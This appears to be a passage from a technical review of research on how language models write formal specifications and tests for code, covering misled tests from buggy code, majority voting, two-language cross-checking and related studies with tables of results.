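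*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example from real Java software. A method takes the text of a tooltip, the note that appears when a user points at part of an image, and places it between quotation marks in a web page's HTML. A quotation mark inside the text would end it early, so the method should replace each one with `&quot;`, but it doesn't.

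| Tooltip text | Faulty method returns | Corrected method returns |
|---|---|---|
| `Pipes` | `title="Pipes" alt=""` | `title="Pipes" alt=""` |
| `5" pipes` | `title="5" pipes" alt=""` | `title="5&quot; pipes" alt=""` |

In the second row, a browser would take the faulty method's tooltip to be just "5".

A model that saw the faulty method, but no separate requirement, described it as returning a title that contains "the provided parameter value". As a specification, this requires the value to appear in the output unchanged. The faulty method always does this, but the corrected method doesn't when the value is `5" pipes`. The model used this description to write three tests that the faulty method passes and the corrected one fails, and it wrote no test that exposes the fault.

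The description also includes the statement that the text "should be properly escaped", which makes the missing step the caller's job. Some programs do divide the work that way, so a reviewer would need to know what the developers intended before rejecting the description. When Zhao and colleagues told the model to look for mistakes before describing the method, its new description required the replacement, and five of the resulting tests exposed the fault.

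### Specifications for 903 incorrect programs

Wang and colleagues gave their models the requirement as well as the code. They collected 1,403 C programs (500 correct and 903 incorrect) that people had written for 500 programming contest problems. They had three models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro) write a specification for each program in ACSL, a specification language for C, without telling the models whether the program was correct. They turned off the models' reasoning mode, so the results may understate what these models can do. The Frama-C verifier then tried to prove that each program satisfied its specification.

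An incorrect program should fail this check, but it can also fail because the specification is wrong or the proof is too hard. Wang and colleagues therefore ran each incorrect program on up to 40 contest tests and recorded which outputs the specification accepted. The table shows how they classified the 2,709 attempts, three per incorrect program.

| Category | Verifier | Behaviour on the tests | Attempts |
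|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | fails | accepts under 60% of the wrong outputs | 676 |
| Wrong | fails | accepts 60% or more of the wrong outputs | 368 |
| Weak | passes | accepts 60% or more of the wrong outputs and rejects at most 10% of the right ones | 74 |
| Misled | passes | any other result | 111 |
| Unclassified | fails | too few usable tests or too many timeouts | 501 |
| Invalid ACSL | not run | none | 979 |

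Only a quarter of the attempts produced a specification that counted as correct, and the three models differed by less than two percentage points. The true share could be higher, because the automatic method left some specifications unclassified. GPT-5.5 wrote 303 of these, often with complicated definitions that the tests could not evaluate. When people sorted a sample of 150 specifications by hand, they judged 41 correct and left 7 unclassified, compared with 29 correct and 30 unclassified for the automatic method. However, the automatic rule does not check whether a specification accepts right outputs, so one that rejected everything would count as correct.

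The boundary between misled and weak is also uncertain. An exact copy of a faulty formula accepts everything the faulty program outputs, so the published rule would apparently classify it as weak. Hand sorting gave similar totals to the automatic method (48 misled and 27 weak, compared with 45 and 30), which is somewhat reassuring. The combined figure of 185 incorrect programs that passed is more certain because it depends only on the verifier.

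That is 7% of the attempts, but correct programs rarely passed either. The last column below assumes that half of the programs being checked are correct.

| Specifications by | Correct programs that pass | Incorrect programs that pass | Share of passing programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 61% |

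If a verifier proves that a program satisfies a specification written by GPT-5.5, that is decent evidence that the program is correct. When GPT-5.4-mini writes the specification, such a proof raises the chance that the program is correct only from 50% to 61%.

Wang and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on the incorrect programs with the code hidden. A model may therefore have written some of the misled specifications by misreading the problem in the same way as the contestant, without copying the code. Studies of AI-written tests include this comparison.

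### Tests written with and without the code

A test is a specification for a single input, so the term "misled" can apply to tests as well. A test is misled if the faulty program passes it and the corrected program fails it, and revealing if the faulty program fails it and the corrected program passes it.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write programs from task descriptions and kept those with faults that were fairly hard to detect. Tests requested later in the same conversation as the code revealed about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a new session from the description alone revealed about 25%.

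The code itself seems to cause the difference, since a new session did not help when it included the code. In new sessions, adding the code to the description lowered detection by an average of 13 percentage points. Removing the description and leaving only the code lowered it by two more points, so the models had evidently made little use of the description once they could see the code. Telling them to reason step by step, summarise the code first or check their own tests did not make up the loss.

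Common measures of test quality would not have exposed the problem. Tests written from the description had high coverage, running more than 95% of the programs' lines on average, whether or not the model had also seen the code. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) likewise reports that coverage can be a moderate guide to bug detection when models write tests from correct code, but is a poor one when the code is faulty.

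Zhao and colleagues had 11 models write tests for 318 human-written Java methods with real bugs. The table gives the average number of tests per model, out of roughly 3,000 to 5,000 in each row. "Description" means a description that the model itself wrote from the faulty code.

| Model wrote tests from | Misled tests | Revealing tests |
|---|---|---|
| faulty code | 138 | 104 |
| faulty code, after looking for mistakes | 174 | 138 |
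| faulty code and description | 146 | 122 |
| description only | 113 | 187 |
| description only, after looking for mistakes | 87 | 230 |
| neither, only the surrounding code | 64 | 95 |
| corrected code | 16 | 304 |

Hiding the faulty method more than halved the number of misled tests and reduced the number of revealing ones by only nine. But without the method or a description, the models were often guessing, and only 57% of their tests passed on either version of the program. Replacing the code with a description worked better, whereas adding the description while leaving the code in view achieved little. Telling the model to look for mistakes with the code in view produced more misled tests as well as more revealing ones.

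A description written from faulty code can contain the same fault. Even after looking for mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Pro preserved the bug in 48 of its 318 descriptions and described the correct behaviour in 198. The 48 that preserved the bug accounted for more than half of the methods with misled tests. The bugs come from a well-known public collection, so a model may sometimes reproduce a memorised fix instead of deriving it.

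Models that were better at writing bug-revealing tests from corrected code also tended to write more tests that expected the buggy behavior when given faulty code. A model that reads code accurately can carry the code's mistakes into its tests, so using a stronger model does not necessarily solve the problem.

Models that have seen a program do not always write tests that match its behaviour. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, made small changes to public contest programs that altered their behaviour, then asked eight models to write tests for the altered programs. About 24,000 of the 119,000 tests failed, and over 99% of the failing tests passed on the original program. For example, one program that counted distinct strings had been altered to skip the last one. Given ten different strings, it printed 9, but GPT-5.2's test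 expected 10.

Haroon and colleagues count this as a weakness because they wanted tests that match the new code. It would be an advantage for someone looking for faults. But the models had probably seen these programs or similar ones in training, and they would have no familiar original to rely on for a new requirement.

### Keeping only the checks that pass

Many tools that generate tests accept a test only if the current code passes it. This makes sense for protecting correct code against later changes, but when the code is faulty, it discards every test that would reveal the fault.

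*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) inserted artificial faults into 145 real changes to three Python libraries and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the faulty code. Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of the tests were misled, meaning that they treated the faulty behavior as correct. In SciPy, for example, one fault made a function raise an error when the user omitted an optional setting, and the model wrote a test that required the error. Another 2% to 5% of the tests revealed the fault by failing. An ordinary tool would have discarded these, but the study kept some failing tests.

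When Charoosaei and colleagues followed the misled tests through later changes to the libraries, 83% to 91% still required the faulty behavior at the end. A developer who fixes the fault will see the test fail and may think the fix is a mistake.

The same thing happens if a developer tells a model to revise a specification until the program verifies. An incorrect program can verify only if its specification allows a wrong output, so revising the specification for such a program either produces a weak or misled specification or never gets the program to verify.

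### What the proof needs from the code

The simplest remedy is to hide the code, but a verifier often needs details that only the code contains. Proving something about a loop requires a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after each repetition. For a loop that adds up a list, the invariant might be that `total` equals the sum of the first `i` items. Nobody could write this from the function's signature alone (its name, inputs and result type), because `total` and `i` appear only inside the code.

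Wang and colleagues measured how much worse the three models did on the 500 correct programs when the code was hidden. The table shows how many of their specifications verified, with the three models combined.

| Model was given | All programs | Programs without loops | Programs with loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| requirement and signature | 9.3% | 42% | 0.4% |
| requirement and code | 18.5% | 57% | 8% |
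| code only | 22.7% | 61% | 12% |

When the code was hidden, the success rate fell by about a quarter for programs without loops, and almost nothing verified for programs with loops.

The code-only figure overstates the value of copying, because these programs were all correct and a copied specification verifies just as easily when the program is wrong. In one problem, a shape starts as a single cell, and each step adds every cell that shares a side with it. The correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1, which gives 1, 5 and 13 for the first three shapes. GPT-5.5 saw only the code and wrote a specification with the same formula, and the proof succeeded at once. The proof would also have succeeded if the program and specification had contained the same wrong formula.

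When GPT-5.5 also had the requirement, it specified the shape step by step, with each new shape having 4(n − 1) more cells than the one before. This specification could have exposed a wrong formula. But proving that the formula always agrees with it requires induction, and the verifier could not complete that proof. The correct program therefore failed verification, and a developer who saw only the failure could not tell whether the formula was wrong or the proof was too hard for the verifier.

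One way around the trade-off is to divide the specification between two models. The first writes the preconditions (which inputs are allowed) and postconditions (what the result must be) without seeing the code. The second reads the code and adds the loop invariants. The verifier checks these invariants, so a bad one can block a proof but cannot make a wrong program pass, provided the second model cannot change the conditions or add assumptions.

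Wang and colleagues developed a less strict method called RULER. The model first works out the conditions from the requirement alone, much as the students who checked the launch interceptor programs studied the requirement before reading the code. It then sees the code and writes the full specification, which it revises for up to three rounds using feedback from the verifier. A model acting as a judge can stop the revisions even if verification has failed, because failure may be the right result when the program is incorrect.

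| | Basic prompt | Requirement first | Requirement first, then revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs that verified (of 1,500 attempts) | 277 | 248 | 364 |
| Incorrect programs with a correct specification (of 2,709 attempts) | 676 | 680 | 799 |

Having the model consider the requirement first made almost no difference on the incorrect programs. Revision helped mainly by repairing invalid ACSL. The number of valid specifications for incorrect programs rose from 1,730 with the basic prompt to 2,205 with revision, but the share of them that were correct fell from 39% to 36%.

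For GPT-5.5, revision lowered the number of correct specifications from 256 to 251 out of 903 programs, a difference that could easily be chance. But the model's success rate peaked after the first round and then declined, and Wang and colleagues suggest that further feedback can make a good specification more like the faulty code.

### Asking a model for a verdict

A developer could skip the specification and ask a model whether the code meets the requirement. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, found that models often rejected correct code, although seeing the code might be expected to make them too lenient. On one set of short Python tasks, GPT-4o accepted only 52% of the correct programs when it had to answer yes or no, and 11% when the prompt also asked it to explain any problem and fix it. With the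 same change in prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 78% to 67%.

That study used only correct programs, so it could not show whether the stricter prompts caught more faults. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), Jin and Chen added faulty ones. On the same tasks, GPT-4o now rejected 26% of correct programs and accepted 2% of faulty ones with the yes-or-no prompt. With the longest prompt, it rejected 73% of correct programs and accepted no faulty ones. (The yes-or-no rejection rate in the earlier study was 48%, so these figures depend heavily on the details of the experiment.)

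Jin and Chen also sorted about 4,200 explanations that five models gave for rejecting correct code. Nearly half described supposed logic errors, 14% relied on a requirement that the task did not contain, and 13% described supposed boundary errors, such as using "<" where "≤" belonged. A model reviewing the discount program could likewise mistake a correct "age > 65" for a boundary error.

More recent models can do much better. Wang and colleagues also tried HoarePrompt, a method in which a model describes in ordinary language what is true at each point in the code, then decides whether the program meets the requirement. With GPT-5.5, it accepted 87.5% of correct programs and 6.4% of incorrect ones in a sample of 557. If half of all programs were correct, about 93% of those HoarePrompt accepted would be correct, compared with 87% of those that passed verification against GPT-5.5's specifications.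 HoarePrompt also accepted more than three times as many of the correct programs as verification did.

The formal specifications did worse than guessing by the measure that Wang and colleagues published. But that measure counts rejecting an incorrect program as a success only if the specification was also classified as correct. A developer who accepted the programs that verified would do better than guessing with any of the three models, though worse than with GPT-5.5's verdicts.

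## Specifications written separately from the same requirement

Hiding the code stops a specification writer from copying its mistakes, but the writer can still misread the requirement in the same way as the programmer. A weak specification can also miss faults even if it shares none of the code's mistakes.

When tests miss a fault, it is hard in practice to tell whether they share the code's misreading of the task or never tried an input that exposes the fault. When Konstantinou and colleagues had models write tests from the task description alone, the tests still missed about three-quarters of the faults in the same model's code. Some of the misses were probably shared misreadings. But for each task the researchers had picked the faulty program that failed the fewest reference tests, so in many cases the new tests may never have tried such an input. On one benchmark, even tests written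 from deliberately vague or incomplete descriptions found 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written from the full description together with the code.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) studied specifications for 500 real issues from Python projects. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85% of the issues unaided. Given a correct formal specification to verify its fix against, it fixed 95%, partly because the specification also showed which functions to change. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than unaided.

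The model's errors in the two tasks tended to fall on the same issues. Auditors, also language models, examined the self-written specifications without seeing the fixes. They rejected 92.3% of the specifications for issues that the model failed to fix and 50.5% of those for issues that it fixed. These figures imply that the fix and the specification were both wrong on about 14% of issues, compared with 8.5% if the two kinds of error were unrelated. The highest possible figure was 15%, because the model failed to fix only that many. (A fix counted as correct if it passed hidden tests. A stricter audit cut the unaided success rate from 85% to 58%, so the true overlap may be different.)

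Some issues are harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, so specifications can fail together without a shared misreading. The most common defect was that a specification covered only some of the functions involved. This defect also occurred when the model wrote specifications from the issue and the existing code, without seeing a new fix. Only 56% of those specifications passed the audit.

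### When the vote picks the wrong specification

A single specification is often wrong, but asking for many and keeping the most common one can also fail. Dai and colleagues show this with a function called `can_arrange`, which receives a list of numbers and should return the last position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Positions count from 0, so the answer for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] is 1, because the only drop is from 6 to 0.

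They asked the model Qwen3.6-Flash for 30 specifications of this function. Eight were equivalent to the following rule:

- The result is −1, or it is the position of the last drop.

Five were equivalent to the correct rule:

- If the list has a drop, the result is the position of the last one. Otherwise it is −1.

The other 17 were also incorrect, but no other error was as common. A vote therefore picks the rule that eight of the specifications share. That rule sounds much like the requirement, but it allows −1 for every list. Because this weak specification accepts all correct results, it never raises a false alarm that might prompt someone to recheck it.

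This faulty program satisfies it:

```
def can_arrange(arr):
    for i in range(len(arr) - 1, 1, -1):
        if arr[i] < arr[i - 1]:
            return i
    return -1
```

The loop works backwards through the list and should finish at position 1, but it stops at position 2 because Python's `range` leaves out its end value. It therefore never compares the first two numbers. For [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] the program returns −1, which the correct rule rejects but the popular rule allows.

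Accepting a specification whenever two samples match would not help, because the eight wrong specifications form 28 matching pairs and the five right ones form only 10.

Voting is better at removing other kinds of error. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) cites evidence that combining several attempts reduces syntax errors, especially for weaker models. It describes checking a formula's meaning as an open challenge.

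*Safe Autoformalization* (2026) tested voting on safety rules for Amazon's cloud services. Experts judged 20 cases and found the winning specification unsafe in five. An alternative method chooses a specification based on which candidates imply which others. Its choices were safe in all 20 cases, though with so few cases its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. The method's guarantee also depends on an oracle that never approves a false implication, so using a model as the oracle could reintroduce the misreading.

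### Two languages for one requirement

Dai and colleagues try to make matching errors rarer by having the model write each specification in two unfamiliar languages. The procedure has four steps.

1. The model writes ten specifications of the requirement in ordinary logic. These are the seeds.
2. A program cuts the seeds into fragments and turns the fragments into the vocabulary of two new languages. Each language must be able to express every seed, but the same seed must have a different structure in each.
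3. The model writes ten specifications in each language, working from the requirement.
4. A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, compares them across the two languages. The system accepts a specification only if the solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language, meaning that both allow exactly the same results for every input.

The popular wrong rule for `can_arrange` shows how two languages can structure the same rule differently. Its logical form is "the result is −1, or (D and L)", where D means that the list drops at the result and L means that no later drop exists. One language might have a word for "the result is −1, or …", another for "D and …", and a third for L. The rule is then a chain of three words, each containing the next. The other language might also have a word for "the result is −1, or …", but separate words for "and", D and L. The rule then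 takes four words and branches at "and", so swapping words one for one cannot turn one version into the other.

Dai and colleagues call such languages contrapuntal, after music in which independent melodies fit together. A model with a habitual way of writing a formula cannot use the same structure in both languages. But both can still express the wrong rule, because it was one of the seeds, so the model can still make the same mistake twice. The method is only meant to make that less likely.

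Seeding worked for `can_arrange`. The correct seeds supplied fragments that prevent a specification from always allowing −1. The model used these fragments in both languages, and the solver matched the resulting specifications.

### How often the accepted specifications were right

The main experiment covered 161 short Python tasks from HumanEval+ and 175 harder contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Dai and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, and ran Qwen3.6-Flash both with and without its thinking mode. They compared the two-language method with voting and with round-trip translation. In round-trip translation, a model translates a specification into English and back into logic, and the system keeps the specification if the original and final formulas are equivalent.

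A specification counted as correct if it accepted the reference results and rejected at least one wrong result from every mutant (a program with a deliberate or known bug). It could still count as correct if the solver timed out on up to a fifth of the reference results. The table averages the three model settings. Coverage is the share of tasks for which a method accepted at least one specification. The other columns give the share of accepted specifications that were correct, with each of those tasks weighted equally.

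| Method | HumanEval+ coverage | Correct | LiveCodeBench coverage | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two languages | 30% | 58% | 9% | 48% |
| Voting | 73% | 37% | 49% | 23% |
| Round trip | 65% | 41% | 52% | 20% |

Multiplying coverage by correctness gives a rough estimate of how many correct and wrong specifications a developer would receive. For 100 HumanEval+ tasks, voting would supply about 27 correct specifications and 46 wrong ones, and the two-language method about 17 correct and 13 wrong. For 100 LiveCodeBench tasks, voting would supply about 11 correct and 38 wrong, and the two-language method about 4 correct and 5 wrong. Voting supplies more correct specifications, but a developer has no way to tell them from the wrong ones.

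The advantage is smaller if each accepted specification counts equally instead of each task. On HumanEval+, 67% of accepted specifications were correct, compared with 58% for voting. On LiveCodeBench, 58% were correct, compared with 44% for voting. The LiveCodeBench results are also based on few cases, since 9% coverage is 46 of the 525 combinations of task and model setting.

A specification counted as incorrect if it missed even one mutant, so an incorrect one can still be useful. Among accepted specifications that allowed all the intended results, those from the two-language method rejected 98.6% of mutants on HumanEval+ and 96.2% on LiveCodeBench. Those from the best alternative rejected 92.8% and 78.3%.

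Round-trip translation did poorly because it never compares the formula with the original requirement. If a model misreads "over 65" as "age ≥ 65", a good translator will turn that into "customers aged 65 or over" and then back into "age ≥ 65". The two formulas match, although both are wrong.

Part of the two-language method's advantage over voting may come from giving no answer on some tasks. A vote always has a winner, even if only two of the 30 samples support it. A vote that required half of the samples to agree would also cover fewer tasks, and its answers would probably be right more often. Dai and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal coverage.

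They tested whether the design of the languages matters with a variant that split the seeds at random into two halves, built one language from each, and kept the same rule for accepting specifications. The share of correct specifications fell by 15%, or by 34.5% when each task counts equally, so using two different languages is not enough. On `can_arrange`, one of these languages produced no correct specifications, and the popular wrong rule appeared in both. Because the variant dropped two requirements at once (that both languages can express every seed, and that their structures differ), it does not show which requirement matters more.

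### What fewer matching errors are worth

Dai and colleagues also measured error coincidence, the share of pairs of wrong specifications that are wrong in the same way. For pairs written in ordinary logic, this share was 25.2% on HumanEval+ and 10.1% on LiveCodeBench. For pairs with one specification from each new language, the share was 21.9% and 5.7%.

How much this helps depends on how often the model is right. Suppose both specifications are wrong in 60% of pairs, both are right in 20%, and only one is right in the remaining 20%. Two right specifications always match. At an error coincidence of 25%, another 15% of all pairs match because they share an error, so 15/(15 + 20) = 43% of matches are wrong. At 5%, only 3% of all pairs share an error, so 3/(3 + 20) = 13% of matches are wrong. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a harder task, where both are wrong in 80%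 of pairs and both are right in 5%.

| Error coincidence | Matches that are wrong, easier task | Matches that are wrong, harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 43% | 80% |
| 21.9% (HumanEval+, two languages) | 40% | 78% |
| 10.1% (LiveCodeBench, one language) | 23% | 62% |
| 5.7% (LiveCodeBench, two languages) | 15% | 48% |
| 5% | 13% | 44% |

The reduction measured on HumanEval+ would barely change how much a developer can trust a match, while the reduction on LiveCodeBench is more useful. The table also shows how accepted specifications could be wrong more often on LiveCodeBench even though errors coincided less there. There are more ways to get a harder problem wrong, so matching errors are less common, but the share of correct answers falls by a larger proportion.

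With ten specifications in each language, the solver compares up to 100 pairs. If every specification is wrong, an error coincidence of 5% still produces about five matches, and the system accepts a wrong specification. This fits the 216 failures that Dai and colleagues examined. In 84 of them, the method had accepted a wrong specification, and in most of those cases none of the seeds had been correct.

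Each run used a single model for the seeds and for the specifications in both languages. The experiment therefore measures the effect of changing the language while the model's training and tendencies and the wording of the requirement stay the same. No one has yet reported results with a different model for each language.

### Cross-checks with a different kind of reader

In *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), one model describes a finished specification in plain English without seeing the requirement. Another model then compares that description with the original wording of the requirement, a step that the round trip tested by Dai and colleagues does not include.

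They tested the two-step method on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements, some with planted errors and others with harmless rewrites. The score is the average of the share of good statements accepted and the share of bad ones rejected. For contracts in the verification language Dafny, a model that saw both texts at once scored 84.0, and 88.9 when it was also given a list of harmless rewrites and common errors. The two-step method scored 93.1. The pattern was similar in three other formal languages.

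The share of bad statements caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points when the describing model could see the requirement. A reader who knows what a specification should mean apparently tends to read that meaning into it, much as a test writer who has seen the code tends to write tests that expect its existing behaviour.

The benefit depends on the judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored above 91 in all four languages when given both texts at once, and the extra step added less than a point to its score with the list. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which a round trip did worse than a direct judge. Because the errors in their own test were planted, the scores do not measure how well the method handles mistakes that the judge itself would make. If the specification grants the discount from 65, the description will include that accurately, but a judge that takes "over 65" to include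 65 will miss the error.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) uses a rule-based grammar to check a formula that a language model has written for a sentence. The grammar works out the sentence's possible readings, and a solver checks whether the formula matches one of them. If the grammar can't handle the sentence, the system gives no verdict. The grammar does not share the model's training, so it is less likely to share its biases. But the check can establish only that the formula matches a possible reading, which may not be the intended one. For example, "Every customer has a discount code" could mean one code for everybody or one code each, and a formula for either should pass.

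Some systems already combine several translations. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one that checks chatbot answers against a company's policies. *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the system uses multiple models to translate language into logic. AWS says customers can set a confidence threshold for the translation when they test a policy. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS claims up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses. That figure covers the whole system, so it does not show how much the additional models contribute.

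*HyperLogic* (2026), a set of logic problems in Chinese, went further by combining separate translations by two models with several audits and a review by human experts. The paper still warns that shared misinterpretations may remain.

### A new session, a second model or a person

No published experiment appears to have compared specifications written for the same programs by a re-prompted model, a second model and a person. The closest evidence comes from tests.

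In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build each of three small web-style services five times from written specifications. They measured how many of 46 planted faults different sets of tests detected.

| Tests written by | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| the session that built the program | 85.1% |
| the same model in a new session, from the specification alone | 90.6% |
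| the same model in a new session, from the specification and then also the code | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, from the specification and then also the code | 85.1% |

Tests written in a new session were more thorough, but using a second model did not help. The experiment could not show whether code and tests would share a mistake, because every program that Claude built was correct and the session that wrote it had no misreading to pass on to its tests. Those tests did miss subtle cases. On one service, for example, a key that prevents duplicate payments had to belong to the user rather than the login session. The builder got this right every time but never tested it. In terms of Littlewood and Miller's formula, the experiment measured how weak the checks were but could not measure the covariance.

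The comparison also involves only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 used just over half as many tokens as Claude for the same job. Sion and April point out that the comparison cannot separate the effect of a different provider from that of a difference in ability.

In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) compared models as critics of a test suite. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote tests for existing Python code, then a critic, either Claude again or GPT-5.6 Terra, saw which mutants had survived and wrote more tests to catch them. An early analysis showed a very large advantage for GPT-5.6 Terra, with odds against chance of more than 10⁶⁵ to 1, but nearly all of it came from an output limit that had cut off Claude's longer replies. The corrected experiment found no clear difference.

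In a follow-up, both critics started from the same initial tests. Claude caught 78% of the surviving mutants, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rate was 18 percentage points higher (95% interval 4 to 35 points). One run accounted for much of the gap, and cut-off replies accounted for some of it. The critics saw both the code and the bugs, so the result is weak evidence about which of them would misread a requirement, but it shows that a technical limit such as cut-off replies can easily be mistaken for a benefit of diversity.

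Changing the prompt may matter more for tests than it did for programs, where it had the smallest effect. *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (2026) compared the failures that different test sets triggered in two web applications. It measured overlap as the number of failures triggered by both sets divided by the number triggered by at least one. With the same prompt, tests from two different models had an average overlap of 0.34 in one application and 0.36 in the other. With the same model and different prompts, the overlap was only 0.16 and 0.19.

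These prompts differed in content, with some supplying worked examples and others a list of failure types, whereas the prompts in the programming study differed only in how they told the model to approach the task. One highly structured prompt made every model trigger exactly the same failures. Low overlap isn't always an advantage, though. If one prompt's tests trigger two failures and another's trigger the same two and eight more, the overlap is 0.2, but the first prompt's tests add nothing.

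The best evidence for using a human specification writer is still indirect. Pairing an AI-written program with a human-written one worked better than pairing two AI-written programs on two of the three contest problems that Almeida and colleagues studied. This makes a human writer a reasonable choice when mistakes would be serious, but it does not show how large the benefit would be.

### Types written by a second model

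No experiment appears to have measured how many faults a second model catches by writing only the types. The number is probably limited, because most types exclude little. For `can_arrange` and the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], the faulty program returns −1 and the right answer is 1, and an integer return type allows both.

| What the check requires of the result | Results allowed | Rejects −1 |
|---|---|---|
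| a whole number | unlimited | no |
| −1 or a position from 1 to 4 | 5 | no |
| −1 or the position of the last drop | 2 | no |
| the correct rule | 1 | yes |

The top row is an ordinary type, and the next is about as narrow as types usually get. Neither catches the fault, no matter who writes it. If correct types would expose one faulty program in 20, detection can rise from zero to at most 5% when an author who shares all of the programmer's mistakes is replaced by one who shares none. With a specification as precise as the discount rule, the same change could raise detection from zero to 90% in the earlier example.

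Having a second person write the types can help when the types distinguish things that the programmer overlooked. Suppose one part of the shop's software stores ages in months and another in years. If the second person gives the two units different types, confusing them becomes a type error. Some languages also allow types such as "an age greater than 65", but such a type is a full specification of the discount, and its author can misread the requirement as the author of any other specification can.

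In practice, both writers often work from the same types. Dai and colleagues gave the model each function's signature and types along with the description, since a specification has to refer to the same inputs and outputs as the code. If two authors choose their types freely, many of their disagreements will be harmless. For example, one may use −1 for "no drop" and the other a special empty value.

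### Questions that only a disagreement reveals

Dai and colleagues found that the description of HumanEval task 154 leaves a case unspecified. The function receives two words and must decide whether the second word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside the first. For "abcd" and "cb" the answer is yes, because "bc", a rotation of "cb", occurs inside "abcd".

The description does not specify what should happen if the second word is empty, and "yes" and "no" are both defensible answers. By the usual convention, empty text occurs inside every text, so the answer would be yes. But an empty word has no letters to rotate, so a program that tries each rotation in turn would try none and answer no. The more common answer from Qwen3.6-Flash, in thinking mode, depended on the language it wrote in.

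| Specifications written in | Valid | Most common answer for an empty word | Specifications with that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary logic | 22 | yes | 13 |
| one new language | 10 | no | 8 |
| the other new language | 10 | yes | 10 |

Only two of the specifications in ordinary logic had the rule that returns "no", so a vote would have settled the matter without anyone noticing. The result would have matched the benchmark's reference program, but a user might have wanted the opposite. The conflict between the specifications in the two languages reveals the gap, so the user can decide what the answer should be.

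Agreement between specifications cannot show that they interpret the requirement correctly. Suppose a model takes "over 65" to include 65 in 95% of attempts. Ten attempts will then all include 65 about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), whether or not the shop meant to include customers aged 65. Their agreement shows that the model reads the phrase consistently, but only the shop knows whether that reading is correct.

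*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) also treats agreement between models as weak evidence of correctness and disagreement as a strong reason to look more closely. In one of its projects, the first mistranslation to have gone unnoticed was discovered because a second model, which was being tried to save money, produced a different translation.

Most failures to agree don't lead to such a clear question. Of the 216 failures that Dai and colleagues examined, only 30 were cases where the solver proved that every pair of specifications differed. In others, the solver ran out of time or the model had written invalid formulas. Task 154 is a single case that the researchers noticed while reading results by hand, so nobody knows how often a disagreement points to a real ambiguity.

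A developer can also ask a model directly what a specification leaves open. Sion and April deliberately left five points undecided in one of their specifications. Claude, in a new session with only the specification, asked in four of five runs how to treat upper and lower case in non-English letters, and in three of five whether an empty payment key is valid. Neither the session that built the program nor GPT-5.5 raised either point. None of them asked whether an administrator may read every user's documents.
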